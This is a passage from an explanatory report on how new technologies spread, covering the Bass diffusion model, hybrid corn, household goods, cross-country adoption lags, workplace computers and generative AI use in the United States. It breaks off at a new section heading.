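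Van den Bulte and Lilien found in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* (1997) that when adoption data cover only a short period, the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who have already adopted. In their study of twelve innovations, each 10% rise in observed adoption raised the estimated ceiling by about 5% and p by about 15%, and lowered q by about 10%. Simulated data that followed the Bass model exactly produced similar shifts, which suggests that the shortage of data is a cause. Before growth in adoption starts to slow, many combinations of p, q and the ceiling fit the data almost equally well.

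Van Den Bulte and Lilien found that, in conditions typical of marketing, a forecaster can underestimate the ceiling and p by 20% each and overestimate q by 30%. Suppose 1,000 people will eventually buy a product, with p at 0.02 and q at 0.35. The true early group is 166 people, or 16.6% of buyers. With errors of that size, the forecaster would expect 800 buyers and an early group of 147, or 18.4%. The early share is off by less than two percentage points, but the forecast is 200 buyers too low, so a plausible early share doesn't show that the forecast is sound.

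The errors do not always run in the same direction, so a forecaster can't correct them all by adding a fifth to the estimated ceiling. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* shows that the estimates drift in opposite directions as data accumulate, depending on whether the curve leans towards early or late adoption.

Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, proved a lower limit on the error of any unbiased estimate of the ceiling (one that is right on average), so better statistics can reduce the error only so far. For example, when imitation drives nearly all adoption, each early adopter brings in others at the rate q, because almost everyone is still available to be brought in. The curve therefore looks much the same whether 10,000 or 100,000 people will eventually adopt, until growth begins to slow.

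Under those conditions, nobody can estimate the ceiling reliably until at least two-thirds of the time from launch to peak has passed. Stronger outside influence shortens the wait because more people adopt early without needing to see others do so first. Baek and colleagues found the same pattern in data on products sold by Amazon. The imitation rate is much easier to estimate, so a forecaster may know fairly early how quickly a product is spreading without knowing how many people will eventually adopt it.

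*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) compares several ways of predicting how many households would install solar panels in later quarters. The Bass model's predictions were off by 47% on average, against 16% for the best alternative, which models each household's choice over time. Solar adoption was still at an early stage, and the S-shape that the Bass equation needs had not yet appeared.

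Some methods give better estimates than others when the adoption curve is incomplete. Langrené and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which a search procedure modelled on natural selection gave unbiased estimates from sales before the peak. This is consistent with the work of Baek and colleagues, because their limit also falls before the peak and they accept that estimates can be unbiased but too imprecise to be useful. Sultan and colleagues also proposed starting from the averages of past studies and adjusting them as new data arrive, and Baek and colleagues agree that outside information about the ceiling can overcome their limit.

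Either approach needs past cases that resemble the new one. Langrené and colleagues note that up-to-date estimates of p and q are scarce, and *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) finds few quantitative diffusion models made specifically for AI.

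## Why some people adopt before others

The Bass model describes how fast a product spreads, but not why some people adopt it before others. There are three common explanations. People may imitate those who have already adopted. They may differ in how much they stand to gain, so that each adopts once the product is useful or cheap enough for them. Or some people may have a lasting disposition to try new things. Only the last explanation would support the trait reading of the 16%, in which the same one worker in six adopts early every time.

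### Imitation

People sometimes adopt late because they put things off, but putting things off cannot produce an S-shaped curve, in which adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. Peyton Young (2016), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, considers a group in which everyone who has not yet adopted does so at a steady rate. If 10% of the remaining people in a company of 1,000 take up a tool each month, 100 adopt in the first month, 90 in the second and 81 in the third. Adoption also slows from the start if some people are quicker to adopt than others, because the quicker ones tend to go first and those who remain are slower.

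Young models three ways people might influence each other. Under contagion, a person adopts after contact with someone who already has, or after hearing of the product from outside the group, as in the Bass model. Under a social threshold, she adopts once a large enough share of the group has done so. Under social learning, she waits until earlier adopters' results convince her the product is worth having.

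Social thresholds can lead two groups that start with the same share of adopters to very different levels of adoption. Young gives two examples in which the thresholds follow a bell curve, and anyone whose threshold is zero or below adopts without waiting for others. In one group the average threshold is 50% of the group, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. In the other the average is 10%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 16% of each group adopt unprompted, so a manager who saw only the first month could not tell the groups apart. Suppose that everyone whose threshold has been passed adopts the following month. The first group then goes from 16% to 25%, 31% and 35%, and levels off at 50%, because exactly half the group have thresholds of 50% or less and nobody else has a reason to adopt. The second group goes from 16% to 72% and then to everyone.

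Social learning combines imitation with self-interest. In Young's version, each person starts with a guess about how good the new thing is and revises it as she hears how others have fared. Suppose a worker guesses that a chatbot would save her one hour a week, but it would really save five, and she needs to save three for it to be worth the trouble. If she gives her own guess as much weight as four colleagues' reports, she needs to hear about four reports before her estimate reaches three hours. A colleague with the same beliefs who needs to save four hours would have to hear about twelve. Even people who aren't timid will therefore adopt late if they gain little, start out pessimistic, hold firmly to their first opinion or hear from few adopters.

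Young cites three studies published between 1995 and 2005 as evidence that people learn from others' experience. In his model, adoption always slows down at first, because the people who were optimistic from the start adopt quickly, and most of them have adopted before they have produced enough results to persuade anyone else.

### Unequal benefit

Economists have long had an explanation that doesn't require people to influence each other. Each person has a threshold, the level of usefulness or price at which the product becomes worth adopting. As the product improves or gets cheaper, it passes more people's thresholds. If usefulness rises steadily and the thresholds follow a normal distribution, the adoption curve is the same cumulative normal curve from which Rogers calculated his percentages.

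Suppose an AI tool drafts notes, and programmers and nurses both judge it by the share of drafts they can use without correction. The average programmer finds it worthwhile at 50%. The average nurse needs 60%, because she has to check every draft before it goes into a patient's record and loses more time on a bad one. In both occupations, these thresholds have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

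| Drafts usable without correction | Programmers who have adopted | Nurses who have adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 16% |
| 60% | 84% | 50% |
| 70% | 98% | 84% |

When half the programmers use the tool, 16% of the nurses do, although the two occupations' thresholds differ by only one standard deviation. The example contains no difference in temperament, so the gap doesn't show that programmers are more adventurous. The gap changes as the tool improves, from 14 percentage points in the first row to 34 in the second and third, and back to 14 in the last. If the tool gains five points a year, nurses are always two years behind. The timing reading, on which every workforce reaches the same share at the same date, would therefore fail here, even though both occupations follow the same curve.

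Thresholds also differ within an occupation, since people with the same job title do different mixtures of tasks. Disposition can also affect a person's threshold, since a cautious person may demand more of a new tool than a bold one who does identical work. The threshold model describes the effects of these differences without specifying their causes.

### Why one curve cannot settle the question

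The marketing researchers Van den Bulte and Stremersch (2003), in *Contagion and heterogeneity in new product diffusion*, explain that imitation and unequal thresholds can lead to the same equation. With a suitable spread of thresholds, people who never influence each other produce a Bass curve, including a positive q. In 1994, Albert Bemmaor, another marketing researcher, also derived the Bass curve from a model in which nobody copies anyone. In his model, each person adopts at a random time, and people differ in their tendency to adopt late.

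Van den Bulte and Stremersch illustrate the point with two imaginary countries in which the price of a product falls by about a tenth in each period. Consumers buy as soon as the price drops below what they are willing to pay. On average, these amounts are half as large in the first country as in the second. They are also more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.375 in the first country and 0.273 in the second. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Fitting the Bass model to the resulting sales gives a q/p ratio of 20 in the first country and 6 in the second, though q does not reflect imitation in either. By Mahajan and colleagues' formula, the innovators and early adopters together would be 17% of buyers in the first country and 8% in the second.

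The spread of hybrid corn is ambiguous in the same way. Ryan and Gross described a social snowball, in which farmers imitated one another. In Sutch's account, droughts made the new seed more valuable to many farmers at about the same time, which is a threshold explanation. The curve of adoption dates fits either account.

Young offers a test that partly solves this problem. He divides the rate of new adoption by the share who have adopted multiplied by the share who have not. Under contagion this figure must keep falling, however much people differ in how easily they pick up a tool from others. If it rises, contagion alone cannot be the cause. For the programmers in the example above, who follow a normal curve, the figure is 1.8 when 16% have adopted, 1.6 at the halfway point and 1.8 again when 84% have adopted. Time here is measured in units of two years, which is how long the tool takes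 to improve by one standard deviation. Young's test would therefore rule out contagion as the only cause for the programmers, but only with data from the second half of the curve.

The test cannot confirm contagion, because thresholds that happen to produce a Bass curve would pass it too. It also needs precise data, since Young shows two curves that look almost identical when graphed, although contagion could have produced only one of them. He assumes people mix at random, which they rarely do in a workplace divided into teams. He also warns that the method is no substitute for data on individuals.

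Data on individuals help because the explanations predict different next adopters. If workers imitate each other, a tool should spread from one team to the teams that talk to it. If thresholds matter most, an improvement in the tool should bring in people with similar tasks at the same time, even in offices that have no contact. If disposition matters most, the first adopters should be people who were also first to adopt earlier, unrelated tools. These patterns can overlap. Van den Bulte and Stremersch point out that early sales may lower a product's price and early users' complaints may improve its quality, so each adoption makes the next more likely even without imitation.

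The cause also affects how a seller should set prices. If buyers imitate each other, the seller can launch at a low price to start the process and raise the price later. If they differ only in what they will pay, it makes more sense to start high and cut the price gradually. Similarly, winning over a few respected colleagues is worth an employer's effort if the others copy them, but it does little for nurses whose drafts still need too much correction.

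### Evidence from 28 countries

Comparing many curves can reveal more than studying any single one. Van den Bulte and Stremersch reasoned that q/p should be higher in countries with more unequal incomes if income sets people's thresholds, and higher in cultures that encourage imitation if people imitate each other. They gathered published estimates of p and q for consumer durables such as colour televisions, video recorders and microwave ovens. They were able to match 293 of these estimates, covering 52 products in 28 countries, with data on income and culture.

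They measured culture with four scales by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, using scores from the early 1970s. They also noted whether a product had competing standards, as when video recorders came in incompatible formats. The results below are from the model that included all the factors. The rows on income and culture apply to products without competing standards.

| Feature of the country or product | Reason to expect an effect | Expected q/p | Result |
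|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal incomes | Income sets thresholds | Higher | Higher |
| Individualism | People conform less to their group | Lower | Lower, but the evidence is weak |
| Acceptance of unequal power | People copy those of higher status | Higher | Higher |
| Emphasis on wealth and achievement | People compete for status | Higher | Higher |
| Discomfort with uncertainty | People wait to see how others fare | Higher | Lower |
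| Competing standards | Buyers wait to see which one wins | Higher | Higher |

The best evidence for thresholds is that the q/p ratio is higher in countries with more unequal incomes. Other researchers had predicted the opposite, arguing that rich and poor people mix less in unequal countries, which should weaken imitation and lower q. The size of the effect of inequality is uncertain. A 10% higher Gini coefficient goes with a q/p ratio more than three times as high in the full model, but only about 30% higher in a model without the cultural scores. A second prediction about income, from Bemmaor's model, no longer held once Van den Bulte and Stremersch took culture into account.

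The cultural results support imitation as an explanation, and suggest that people imitate more to keep up with others than to avoid mistakes. q/p was lower in countries where people dislike uncertainty, but it should have been higher if buyers mainly copied others to reduce their risk. Van den Bulte and Stremersch suggested that the most cautious people in those countries may never buy, which would leave only the keener ones on the adoption curve. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result, and their data could not test it.

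The q/p ratio was between 5 and 22 times as high for products with competing standards (personal computers, video recorders and mobile phones) as for other products, depending on which other factors the model included. For these products the effects of culture almost disappeared, and so did the link between inequality and a higher ratio. Buyers who fear choosing the losing format have a reason to wait, whatever their income or temperament. A slow start may therefore mean only that people are waiting to see which format wins.

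Of the 293 estimates, 210 are for the United States, so the comparison between countries depends heavily on the other 83. The estimates also depend on the length of the sales record. Extending it from 10 to 20 years is associated with a 60 to 75% fall in q/p, about as large as the gap between the two imaginary countries. Van den Bulte and Stremersch adjusted for this statistically, but it is a large effect to adjust for. Patna (2009) repeated the analysis with a different set of cultural measures, GLOBE, and found significant effects for four of them.

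These studies concern households buying goods with their own money. A worker whose employer pays for a chatbot does not need a high income to use it, so income inequality probably explains little about AI adoption in offices. The more general finding still applies, which is that adoption data show the effects of both unequal thresholds and imitation, so neither can be the whole explanation.

### Early adopters who imitate

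*New Product Diffusion with Influentials and Imitators* (Van den Bulte and Joshi, 2005) separates why people adopt from when they adopt, whereas people often assume that early adopters decide for themselves and later ones follow. Its model has two groups. Influentials keep up with new developments and may or may not affect each other. Imitators respond only to people who have already adopted, and they do not affect influentials.

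In a hypothetical company of 1,000 people, 100 are influentials and 900 are imitators. Each month, 70% of the influentials who have not yet adopted a new tool do so. Imitators adopt at a monthly rate of 0.3 times the share of the whole company that already uses it. After three months the tool has about 145 users, close to the first 16% of the company. About 97 of them are influentials and 48 are imitators, so a third of the earliest users adopted because others had, and nobody could tell from adoption dates alone which users these were.

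This company gains 70 new users in the first month, then 40, 35, 39 and 46 in the next four, and the number climbs to 75 in the tenth. The dip comes when the influentials have nearly all adopted and the imitators have barely started. Van den Bulte and Joshi showed that sales can recover from such a dip without any change to the product, although many marketing writers think a company must change its product to cross this "chasm". So if AI use at a company stalls after an eager start, the remaining workers have not necessarily rejected the tool.

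Late adopters need not be imitators either. Van den Bulte and Joshi describe a sociological theory in which people of middling status conform the most because they feel insecure about their standing. People of high status feel safe enough to try something unusual, and people of low status have little to lose. If people of high status also have the most money, they adopt first, people of low status adopt last, and those in between imitate. Rogers's description of the late majority as adopting under peer pressure would then fit people in the middle of the curve better than those at the end.

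Van den Bulte and Joshi found that their model fit 33 data sets better than the Bass model did, especially where there was reason to expect two groups. It fit only slightly better than a model in which the strength of outside influence and imitation varies smoothly from person to person. They did not claim that a good fit proves the cause. In their model, the share of influentials in the population can differ from one innovation to the next.

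### A lasting disposition to try new things

Rogers measures innovativeness by when a person adopts, so his measure cannot test whether innovativeness is a trait that causes early adoption. Saying that a farmer adopted early because he was innovative is circular if the only evidence of his innovativeness is that he adopted early. Researchers have to measure the disposition separately and then check whether it predicts behaviour.

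*Personality and Innovation Proneness* (1971) quotes the marketing researchers Robertson and Myers, who had concluded that standard personality tests had "little, if any, relationship to innovative behavior". The article rejects this conclusion as premature, but it also describes attempts to link personality with consumer behaviour as generally disappointing.

In 1978 Midgley and Dowling argued that researchers had defined innovativeness too concretely and had ignored the communication that comes between a person's character and her purchases. For example, two equally curious accountants may adopt a program six months apart because a friend showed it to one of them. According to Weon's doctoral thesis, *Innovativeness*, Midgley and Dowling concluded that a correlation between innovativeness and adoption means nothing without a model of what happens in between. The thesis set out to test such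 a model.

Later researchers used questionnaires and had to decide how general the trait was. A person might be open to new things of every kind, or only to new music or software. A six-question scale published in 1991, developed through six studies, measures innovativeness within a single field that the respondent knows well, and its questions can be adapted to other fields. Goldsmith, Freiden and Eastman (1995), in *The generality/specificity issue in consumer innovativeness research*, surveyed 465 adults to compare general innovativeness with innovativeness in two product fields. Studies since then have usually found a weak positive link between general innovativeness and the adoption of new products.

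*Domain-specific innovativeness*, a meta-analysis of 78 studies with 40,641 participants, reports that the narrower measure is significantly linked to adopting and using products, and to intending to adopt them. "Significantly" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. In a simple sample of 40,641 people, a correlation of 0.01 would pass the usual significance test but would be useless for predicting what any one person will do.

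Another meta-analysis, *Generalizations on consumer innovation adoption* (2011), compared what people intend to adopt with what they actually adopt. Demographic characteristics, such as age and income, explained little of either. Psychographic characteristics, which include attitudes and interests as well as personality, influenced both. This is the most favourable evidence that disposition matters, but someone can be interested in a particular kind of product without having a lifelong taste for novelty.

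The same analysis gives a reason to distrust surveys of people's plans. Consumers were more likely to say they would adopt complex innovations, but the ones they later adopted were simpler and had clearer advantages. Workers who say in a survey that they expect to use an elaborate AI system may end up using a simpler one that writes their emails.

Demographic differences matter in some studies. innovations-report's *Consumer Innovators Know Few Boundaries* summarises research led by Gerard Tellis, in which age, wealth, education and mobility helped to predict how likely people were to try new products across very different cultures. Some characteristics mattered only for certain types of product. Demographic factors can predict behaviour on average and still explain little of the variation between individuals. The differences between product types are harder to reconcile with the idea that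 some people have a general disposition to adopt early.

Studies of opinion leaders, the people whom others ask for advice, support the same conclusion. Van den Bulte and Joshi cite research from 1949 to 1972 that found only a small or moderate overlap between the leaders in one field and those in another. A woman whose friends ask her about clothes may not be asked about politics. Rogers's scoring method hides this variation because it averages a farmer's position over 14 or more innovations. A farmer who adopted machinery early and seed late would be scored as average.

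Even if people who adopt one tool early tend to adopt others early, the first users of two tools can be mostly different people. Suppose all 1,000 workers in a company eventually adopt two unrelated tools, and the adoption dates for each follow a normal curve. The first 16% are 160 people each time. If the dates for the two tools are independent, about 26 of the first 160 users of one tool will be among the first 160 users of the other. With a correlation of 0.2 between the dates the number is about 39, and with a correlation of 0.5, which is strong for human behaviour, it is about 63. A manager who asked the first users of the last new tool to lead the way with AI would do better than chance, but would still miss most of the people who adopt AI first.

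Relying on people's descriptions of themselves adds another problem. *Do early adopters walk the opinion leadership talk?*, a meta-analysis of research on early adopters, suggests that questionnaires may pick out "innovation enthusiasts", who are knowledgeable about the products and highly involved with them. These people may have become enthusiastic because the products suit their lives. Similarly, a programmer who uses AI all day may call herself the first to try anything new because the tool suits her job. To find out whether disposition came first, researchers would have to question workers before the tool arrives, record when each one gets access and when she adopts it, and compare people who do the same tasks.

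## How adoption of earlier technologies differed between countries and industries

Older technologies are the best test of the idea that every workforce reaches the same share of adopters in the same amount of time. Researchers have data on much of the spread of hybrid corn, televisions, telephones and office computers, so they can compare when it began, how fast it went and the level at which it stopped.

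### Hybrid corn outside Iowa

Ryan and Gross studied two communities in the state where hybrid corn caught on fastest. The economist Zvi Griliches looked at most of the country. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, took the share of corn land under hybrid seed in 31 states, year by year, and fitted a logistic curve to each state:

P = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

P is the share of corn land planted with hybrids in year t, K is the ceiling, b is the speed, and a sets the curve's position in time. Griliches dated the start of the spread to when hybrids covered 10% of the land they would eventually cover, because by then farmers could buy good hybrid seed in commercial quantities. The figures below come from his estimates for seven states. The last column applies his curves to a date five years after each state's start.

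| State | Start | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Ceiling | Share of corn land five years after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4.3 | 100% | 95% |
| Wisconsin | 1936 | 6.4 | 91% | 71% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 9.8 | 94% | 48% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 12.9 | 80% | 30% |
| Texas | 1944 | 8.0 | 78% | 49% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 9.8 | 53% | 27% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 8.8 | 80% | 46% |

Timing alone does not explain the differences in how widely US states adopted hybrid corn. In 1940, hybrids covered about 90% of Iowa's corn land and almost none of Georgia's. Counting from the year each state started removes that gap, but after five years the states' shares still ranged from 27% to 95%. The share at which adoption levelled off also varied within states. In Alabama, it ranged from 50% in one farming district to 99% in another.

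Hybrid corn started late in the South mainly because suitable seed was not available, and farmers' caution had little to do with it. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region's growing season, insects and diseases, so in 1936 a Georgia farmer had nothing suitable to buy. Griliches called hybrid corn the invention of "a method of inventing". Seed companies went first to the places where they expected to earn most, those with a lot of corn on large farms. In the Corn Belt, salesmen who called on each farmer sold almost 90% of the seed. Southern farms grew too little corn to pay for such visits, so farmers there bought from stores. Hybrids also spread faster from east to west than from north to south, because the length of the growing season depends on latitude.

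Griliches attributed the differences in the speed of adoption to profit. Hybrid corn raised yields by roughly 20% almost everywhere, so land that had produced 50 bushels an acre gained about 10, and land that had produced 20 gained about 4. The old yield and the average corn acreage per farm together accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between states in speed and about 70% of the variation in the ceilings on adoption. A farmer who grew corn only for his household, a cow and a few chickens had no use for a bigger crop and might never switch.

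In a later article, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) conceded a weakness in his measures of profit. He wrote that "Poor people and poor corn are very closely correlated", so a region might have adopted hybrids slowly because its farmers lacked money or schooling. He had tested an index of living standards and found that it added nothing. He also pointed to the dry western edge of the Corn Belt, where hybrids spread slowly although the farmers were not poor. He thought the factors sociologists stressed, personality, education and social standing, might well decide which farmer in a district went first, but that they varied too little between regions to explain why Iowa was ahead of Alabama.

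Griliches cites a study by the economist Edwin Mansfield in which logistic curves also fitted the spread of diesel locomotives, continuous mining machines and other industrial equipment. Most of the variation in speed was explained by how profitable each innovation was and how much a firm had to invest at the outset.

### Televisions, freezers and mobile phones

Differences other than profit might matter more for consumer goods, since households don't buy them to make money. Gerard Tellis, Stefan Stremersch and Eden Yin (2003), in *The International Takeoff of New Products*, measured the time from a product's launch to its take-off, when sales first jump. Across ten kinds of household goods in 16 European countries, the average was six years. Entertainment products took off about four times as fast as kitchen and laundry appliances, and products took almost twice as long to take off in Mediterranean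 countries as in Scandinavian ones. Culture explained part of the difference between countries, while economic factors were weak and unreliable predictors.

Products can also differ in the shape of their adoption curve after launch. In *Modeling Multinational Diffusion Patterns*, Gatignon, Eliashberg and Robertson (1989) applied one version of the Bass model to six household products in 14 European countries, using data from 1965 to 1980. They let the model's parameters p and q vary with each country's contact with the outside world (foreign mail, telegrams, travel and telephones), its people's mobility (cars and mileage), and the share of women in paid work.

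Gatignon and colleagues could estimate all six products separately only for West Germany and Austria. Putting the p and q values for these two countries into the Bass curve formulas gives the rough size of the early group (innovators and early adopters together) and the time from launch to peak sales.

| Product | Early group, West Germany | Early group, Austria | Years to peak, West Germany | Years to peak, Austria |
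|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwashers | 15% | 17% | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Deep freezers | 9% | 9% | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Lawnmowers | 11% | 15% | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Pocket calculators | 18% | 21% | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Car radios | None | 16% | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Colour televisions | 9% | 13% | 8.4 | 4.3 |

For freezers, the early group is the same size in both countries, but West German sales peaked more than three years later. As with Bass's eleven products, similar shares can go with very different peak dates. The shares are not very stable, since West German car radios have no early group. Some of this variation is noise, because the published values of p and q are rounded. Gatignon and colleagues also thought a few odd values came from short records.

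Their clearest finding was that p was higher for all six products in countries with more contact with the outside world, which supports the idea that some countries tend to adopt first. Sweden, Switzerland and Denmark scored highest on that measure. The effects of other factors varied by product. More mobile populations imitated faster when buying dishwashers, lawnmowers and car radios, but more slowly when buying freezers and colour televisions.

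Gatignon and colleagues could not get usable estimates from one country's data alone for 24 of the 84 combinations of product and country. The problem was worse with mobile phones. Dekimpe, Parker and Sarvary (*Comparing Adoption Patterns*, 1996) fitted the ordinary Bass model to 57 countries and judged none of the results reasonable. The model forecast 217 million eventual subscribers in Morocco, which had fewer than 30 million people, and 14 million in the United States, which had more than 250 million.

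To address this, they set the ceiling from outside information, counting as potential subscribers only people who could read, lived in towns and could afford basic telephone service. This choice strongly affects comparisons of which country is ahead. Suppose two countries each have 10 million people and 100,000 subscribers, but one has 5 million potential subscribers and the other 1 million. Both have reached 1% of the population, but the first has reached 2% of its potential market and the second 10%.

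Countries also differed in when mobile service launched. Dekimpe, Parker and Sarvary (1995), in *Modelling Global Diffusion*, covered 184 countries and treated the year a country first offered service separately from how fast people there took it up. Japan began in 1979 and France in 1985. When they sorted countries into Rogers's groups by launch date, the late majority and the laggards were countries that still had no service in 1993. Governments often decided when service could begin, so a country's place in the order could reflect a licensing decision more than demand for phones.

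### Two centuries of technology in 166 countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They estimated each country's adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival there. The average lag was 47 years in the 2008 version and 45 in the version published in 2010.

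Comin and Hobijn inferred when each country adopted a technology from the growth in its use. In their model, use grows quickly just after a technology arrives and more slowly later, so a country where use is still growing quickly must have adopted it late. For steam and motor merchant ships, the estimated adoption dates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The method gave plausible and precise estimates for 836 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data. Most of the others implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

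| Technology | Invented | Average lag in years | A tenth of countries had a lag below | A tenth had a lag above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 56 | 179 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 54 | 8 | 100 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 25 | 74 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 19 | 67 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 10 | 17 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5 | 11 |

The gap between early and late countries was much larger for older technologies than for newer ones. On average, countries adopted a technology about 4.3 years faster for each decade later it was invented. Part of this trend comes from limits in the data. The records stop in 2003, and Comin and Hobijn used only cases with more than ten years of figures, so a country that went online in 2000 was excluded and no measured lag for the internet could be much longer than a decade. But the trend was almost the same for technologies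 invented before 1950, which the cut-off affects less.

Comin and Hobijn also found that differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in adoption lags and differences between countries for 18%. Another 11% could be attributed to either, because some countries had data only for certain technologies, and 17% remained unexplained. A forecaster would therefore learn more about a lag from knowing the technology than from knowing the country.

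Two countries can adopt a technology at the same time and use very different amounts of it. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated arrival and use separately for 25 technologies. They gave every country the same basic curve, then shifted it sideways for a later arrival and downwards for lighter use. Over two centuries the lags of rich and poor countries converged, while their long-run levels of use moved apart. Suppose telephones reached a rich country 20 years after invention and a poor one after 70, while computers reached them after 10 and 14 years. The gap in arrival has shrunk from 50 years to 4. But if the poor country ends up with half as many telephones per person as the rich one and only a quarter as many computers, the gap in use has grown.

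*How do new technologies diffuse*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries, including newer digital technologies and sustainable energy. It found an average adoption lag of 41 years, and developing economies used the technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. A survey that asks only whether people have ever used a technology would miss most of this difference in intensity.

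### Computers at work in the United States

None of these studies followed workers in offices and factories, but the US government did survey people on whether they used a computer at work. In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1993), Alan Krueger compared the answers from 1984 and 1989.

| Group of workers | Used a computer at work, 1984 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 37% |
| Did not finish high school | 5% | 8% |
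| College graduates | 42% | 58% |
| Blue-collar | 7% | 12% |
| White-collar | 33% | 48% |
| Men | 21% | 32% |
| Women | 29% | 43% |

Personal computers had been on sale equally long for every group in the table, but white-collar workers had reached twice the 16% line by 1984, while blue-collar workers were still below it in 1989. Women's lead over men is hard to reconcile with the idea of early adopters as adventurous people who seek out new tools. Many women worked in clerical jobs, where employers supplied the word processors.

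*Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2005) reports that about 56% of US workers used a computer at work in October 2003. The share was about 80% among managers and professionals and roughly a quarter among production workers. It was around four in five in finance and less than a third in construction. Growth in the overall share had slowed from about 2.5 percentage points a year in the late 1980s to a little over one point a year between 1989 and 2003.

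The slowdown suggests that the whole workforce was approaching a ceiling well below 100%, at least for the jobs and machines of that time. The reason production workers were so far behind after two decades is less clear. They may have had a lower ceiling or adopted more slowly, and three surveys are too few to tell which. The surveys also counted a warehouse worker who scanned boxes into a stock system and an accountant who spent all day in a spreadsheet as one user each, so the results don't show how heavily each person used the technology.

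### S-shaped curves and repeat leaders

Adoption of these technologies tended to follow an S-shaped curve. Griliches's curves for hybrid corn fitted the data closely in all 31 states, and he found similar patterns for combines, corn pickers and hay balers. The fit was close partly because he chose each ceiling (the level at which adoption levels off) to make the data lie on a straight line on a logistic scale, and left out the years when adoption was below 5% or above 95% of that ceiling. He used the logistic curve because it was easy to work with, and noted that a cumulative normal curve would have looked almost the same, so his results cannot show that Rogers's normal curve is the right one.

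Combining groups can also distort the curve. Griliches's estimate of adoption speed was 0.57 for Missouri as a whole but 1.15 or more for three northern districts, about as fast as Iowa. The state looked slow because its districts started at different times and moved at different speeds. A smooth national curve can likewise hide the difference between occupations that have nearly finished adopting and those that have barely begun.

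In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies no longer follow an S-shaped logistic curve once researchers measure how much people use them as well as whether they have them. One reason is that the amount people use has no natural ceiling. After a household adopts electricity, it can go on using more for decades as it buys more appliances.

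The same countries also tend to adopt new technologies early. Comin and colleagues found that countries' rankings were very highly correlated across technologies. Comin and Hobijn estimate that the United States adopted steamships 93 years earlier than the average country, telephones 52 years earlier and personal computers 6 years earlier. Among American workers, college graduates were much more likely than others to use computers in both 1984 and 1989. These patterns are the best historical support for expecting the first users of a new tool to resemble the first users of the last one.

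The order in which countries adopt technologies can change, though. Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan adopted telephones about 25 years later than the average country, and later than sub-Saharan Africa, but they were level with the average for personal computers. Latin America fell from 15 years ahead of the average for telephones to two years behind for personal computers. Japan was only slightly ahead of the average for steamships but was ahead of the United States for mobile phones.

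The size of the leading group varied between places and technologies. The ceiling on hybrid corn's share of corn land was 100% in Iowa and 53% in Louisiana, so the first 16% of hybrid corn land was 16% of all corn land in Iowa but about 8.5% in Louisiana. White-collar workers, who led in the use of office computers, made up more than half of the American workforce.

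## Generative AI at work by country, industry and occupation

Generative AI is a fairer test of the timing reading than hybrid corn was. Georgia's farmers started planting hybrid corn twelve years after Iowa's, largely because nobody had bred a suitable seed for them. ChatGPT opened to users in the United States and most of Europe at about the same time, in November 2022, and anyone with a browser could use it for free. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report in *Mind the Gap* that the paid version also costs about the same in the United States and Europe. If every workforce reached about the same share of users a given time after a launch, that share should now be similar across countries, industries and occupations.

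### The United States since 2024

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have tracked AI use since August 2024 through the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64. The questionnaire explains what generative AI is, gives examples such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and asks people with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The economists' series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* gives the share who answered yes, and their matching series covers the information industry, which includes publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications.

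| Survey wave | All workers | Information industry |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.3% | 64.7% |
| November 2024 | 31.0% | 56.6% |
| February 2025 | 32.7% | 59.7% |
| May 2025 | 35.1% | 59.3% |
| August 2025 | 37.4% | 69.0% |
| November 2025 | 40.7% | 70.3% |
| February 2026 | 43.4% | 68.4% |
| May 2026 | 45.2% | – |

Use among all workers fell in late 2024 and then rose every quarter. The largest gain was 3.4 points in November 2025, and the gain in May 2026 was 1.8 points. Each recent wave includes about 3,500 workers, so chance alone could shift the change between two waves by about two points, and the smaller gain may not mean that growth is slowing.

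The question is modelled on one that the US government asked about computers between 1984 and 2003, so the results can be compared with Krueger's figures. In 1989, eight years after IBM launched its personal computer, 37% of American workers used a computer at work. Generative AI reached the same share less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Its early adoption was easier because it runs on computers that employers had already bought.

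About 65% of workers in the information industry used generative AI in August 2024, a level the workforce as a whole had not reached by May 2026. The industry is small, so each wave includes few of its workers and the figure fluctuates, but a lead of at least 24 points in every wave is too large to be chance. The timing reading therefore fails within a single country.

### Seven countries surveyed at the same time

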